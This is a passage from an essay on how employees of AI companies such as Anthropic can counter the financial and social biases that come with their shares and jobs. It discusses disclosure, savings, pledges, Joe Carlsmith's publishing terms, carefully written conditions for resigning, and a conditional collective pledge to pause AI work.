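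An employee could ask whether she would accept a safety report if a rival company had written it. Asking takes little effort and has better experimental support than most of the other safeguards. However, in both supporting experiments a researcher told people what to do and measured the effect soon afterwards. An employee would need to keep asking for years, and the bias she is trying to correct makes her less likely to think of it.

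Someone else could remind the employee. At a house party, a guest who worries about AI risk suggested to an Anthropic capabilities researcher that staff publish the events that would make them leave. The researcher expected people to copy a standard statement that would have no consequences. The guest then proposed a private conversation every six months to help the researcher explore their views. The researcher thought this would feel like an inquisition. By the guest's account, the researcher had run out of good objections by the end, but they parted without exchanging contact details.

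### Telling people about the shares

Many employees disclose their shares when they write about their company. Readers should know about the shares, but disclosure does little to protect employees' own judgement and could even make their advice worse.

In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people who saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance had to guess its value, with help from an adviser who could examine it closely. Advisers paid more for accurate guesses suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers paid more for high guesses suggested about $20 if this incentive was secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it. Guessers who were told about the incentive allowed for the bias, but not by enough, and they did worse than guessers who were not told.

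One explanation is that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning. They may have misled people on purpose, whereas the main worry about AI staff is sincere bias. But an employee who has disclosed her shares may similarly feel that she has dealt with the problem.

### Savings, sales and pledges

Savings protect employees against lifestyle drift. 80,000 Hours also advises employees to keep asking whether they could switch to another job and whether their recent decisions have made switching harder.

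Savings can't make up for everything an employee would give up by leaving. For example, someone with $3 million in unvested shares and $200,000 in savings, enough to live on for two years, could afford to leave but would lose the shares. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and most people who stay longer have more to lose.

Selling shares as soon as they vest reduces an employee's financial stake in the company. If the same employee also has $2 million in vested shares, a 10% fall in the price costs her $500,000, compared with $300,000 if she has sold them. US securities rules let employees arrange sales on a fixed schedule if they set it up when they have no inside information. With a schedule, she also doesn't have to decide each month whether the company's prospects are good enough to keep holding. The lock-up prevents most Anthropic staff from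 selling much before 2027.

Refusing shares altogether goes further, but an employee who does so still has the same colleagues and the same habit of defending the company. In the valuation experiment, agents on a flat fee were still biased towards their clients. One Anthropic employee thought fairly seriously about giving up all his equity, mainly so that the company would have someone visibly free of financial bias in a crisis. He didn't expect it to improve his own decisions much.

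A binding donation pledge limits how much an employee comes to depend on the money, though she may still want the company to succeed for her charities' sake. When Anthropic was recruiting Vendrov, it asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity. He said yes, unsure whether the job offer depended on his answer. A pledge made in that situation is still binding, but it is weaker evidence of what the person cares about.

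Two experiments in the Philippines show how well people can bind themselves:

- Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered bank customers an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount they had chosen. Of those offered it, 28% accepted. After a year, the average balance of everyone who received the offer had grown by 81 percentage points more than that of a control group.
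- Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't.

So binding oneself can work, but most people decline to do it, perhaps including those who need it most. These savers and smokers also had goals that they would probably still endorse later, whereas an employee may later have a good reason to change her mind. This is a bigger problem for a promise to quit than for a donation, since someone who changes her mind about AI will seldom regret having paid for malaria nets. Parfit's Russian faced the same problem with his estates.

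Another person who replied to Meissner was sceptical of locking anything in. They suggested that most people who seem to drift have moved somewhere that meets their need for belonging or status in less altruistic ways. They thought pledges were unlikely to counter those needs for long, and that it might be better to find friends who help to meet them. That seems plausible for conformity, but friends can do little to reduce the financial incentive of $3 million in unvested shares.

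### Joe Carlsmith's safeguards

Joe Carlsmith combined several of these methods and described them in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), published just before he started at Anthropic. He had already published many of his core views on AI. He also made uncomfortable statements about his new employer, writing that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own.

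These statements are a better record than a general promise to stay independent because they are specific enough to check. Anyone could ask him every November whether he still believes them and, if he doesn't, what changed his mind.

He also agreed terms for his writing with Anthropic, which has to approve anything he publishes specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated about his plans. He recognised that social pressure or a lack of time might still restrict his writing, and said he would treat this as a strong reason to leave.

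| Safeguard | What it protects against | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views published before he joined | Forgetting or reinterpreting what he used to think | Whether his later statements match them |
| Agreed terms for writing | Pressure to keep quiet | What he publishes, but not what he decides to leave out |
| Finances that let him leave comfortably | Dependence on his salary and shares | Nothing, unless he publishes his accounts |
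| Readiness to leave if he can't write freely or decides the job is a mistake | Staying out of habit | Whether he leaves, but not whether he should have |

Carlsmith has continued to publish since joining Anthropic. He posted a talk about human-likeness in AI safety in December 2025, and the next month he published *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026), the ninth essay in a series on alignment that he had begun before he joined. He spoke at Yale Law School in March about documents like the constitution he helped write for Claude. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026), he says that such a document should ideally cover every model of interest, including those a company uses only internally, but that Claude's covers only the main production models.

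That is a mild public criticism of his own project. The talk was about his work, so under his terms Anthropic presumably had to approve it. This is modest evidence that the arrangement works. An essay that could lose the company customers or help a bill it opposes would be a harder test, but he may never have wanted to write one.

The financial safeguard has probably become harder to keep. If Carlsmith's shares vest on the same schedule as Coxon's, his first ones vested around May 2026.

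His plan for leaving is the loosest of the four. If he concludes that working at Anthropic is a mistake, he hopes to "simply admit that I messed up, and to leave". But he would be making that judgement after years in a job that could have changed him. He thought the most likely reason he would leave was that he could do better work elsewhere.

### Conditions for leaving

The Anthropic employee who listed reasons for quitting wrote some of them before joining and others as new issues came up. Some of the reasons apply automatically if an event happens, while others depend on the employee's judgement. The employee also promised not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet, which is sensible because both are tempting excuses.

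One of the conditions is that the employee would quit if Anthropic abolished its Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The trust has the power to appoint most of the company's board. A critic replied that it already had little influence in practice, because its members worked on it part-time and the company's leaders seemed to have a large say in who joined the board. The employee disagreed, pointing out that the trust receives reports on a model's dangers before the model is released. The condition covers only abolition, so it would not be met if the trust continued to exist but had no influence.

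Stricter wording would solve that problem but might commit an employee to a mistake. Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself in an interview, said he couldn't name a test result that should make a company stop. The decision would depend on how strong the evidence was that the model was safe and, in unclear cases, on whether a pause would persuade governments and rivals to act. He may be right about companies. An employee's resignation has much less effect on governments than a company's pause, so she can use a simpler rule.

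Nadia's condition for leaving was that the company released a model that failed her team's tests. Suppose that when this condition is met, leaving is the right choice 70% of the time. Whether she should make the condition strict or flexible depends partly on how good she is at recognising her own excuses.

- If she always leaves, she is wrong 30% of the time.
- If she reconsiders alone, she might correctly decide to stay in 90% of the cases where staying is right, but talk herself into staying in 60% of the cases where she should go. She is then wrong 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45% of the time.
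- If outside advisers have to accept her reasons, they might let her stay in 80% of the cases where staying is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. She is then wrong 27% of the time.

The advisers do only slightly better than the strict rule, and if wrongly staying does twice as much harm as wrongly leaving, the strict rule is the better choice. But if she wrote the condition badly, so that leaving is right only 40% of the time when it is met, the strict rule is wrong 60% of the time, while the advisers are wrong 24% of the time. So a strict condition is worth having only if she has written it carefully.

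"I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" is a badly written condition. It names no event and no date, and Nadia could excuse each small compromise as it came. "I will leave if any model ever fails a test" has the opposite fault, since the test might be broken. This version is better:

> If the company releases a model that failed my team's hacking test or got no clear result on it, I will resign within 60 days. I will stay only if I can name a fact about the model or the test that I don't know today, 1 March 2027, and Priya and Daniel both agree that I would have accepted it today as a reason to stay. My pay, my pledges, other companies' plans and the good I could do by staying don't count, because I have already considered them. I may revise this every March, but not while a release is pending.

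This condition covers the unclear result that Nadia explained away. It lets her learn something new about the model, but not treat the race argument as new. Priya and Daniel should neither have a stake in the company nor be campaigning against it. They may not be able to see the test results, so Nadia could still mislead them, or herself, about what the new fact means. The condition will also sometimes make her leave when she could have done more good by staying.

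An employee who resigns alone also loses whatever influence she had inside the company. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge to avoid this. Each signatory would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months, but only if at least N employees at every frontier developer signed. This answers part of the race argument, since no company would fall behind because only its staff had stopped. The first step would be a survey to find out whether employees would sign any version of the pledge.

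People risk little by signing if they don't expect the pledge to reach N signatures. They could sign for the credit and never have to stop work, so the number of signatures would be weak evidence of how many people would keep the promise. A small N makes the promise more serious, but a stoppage by fewer people slows development less. With a long K, people could lose their unvested shares if their employers dismissed them.
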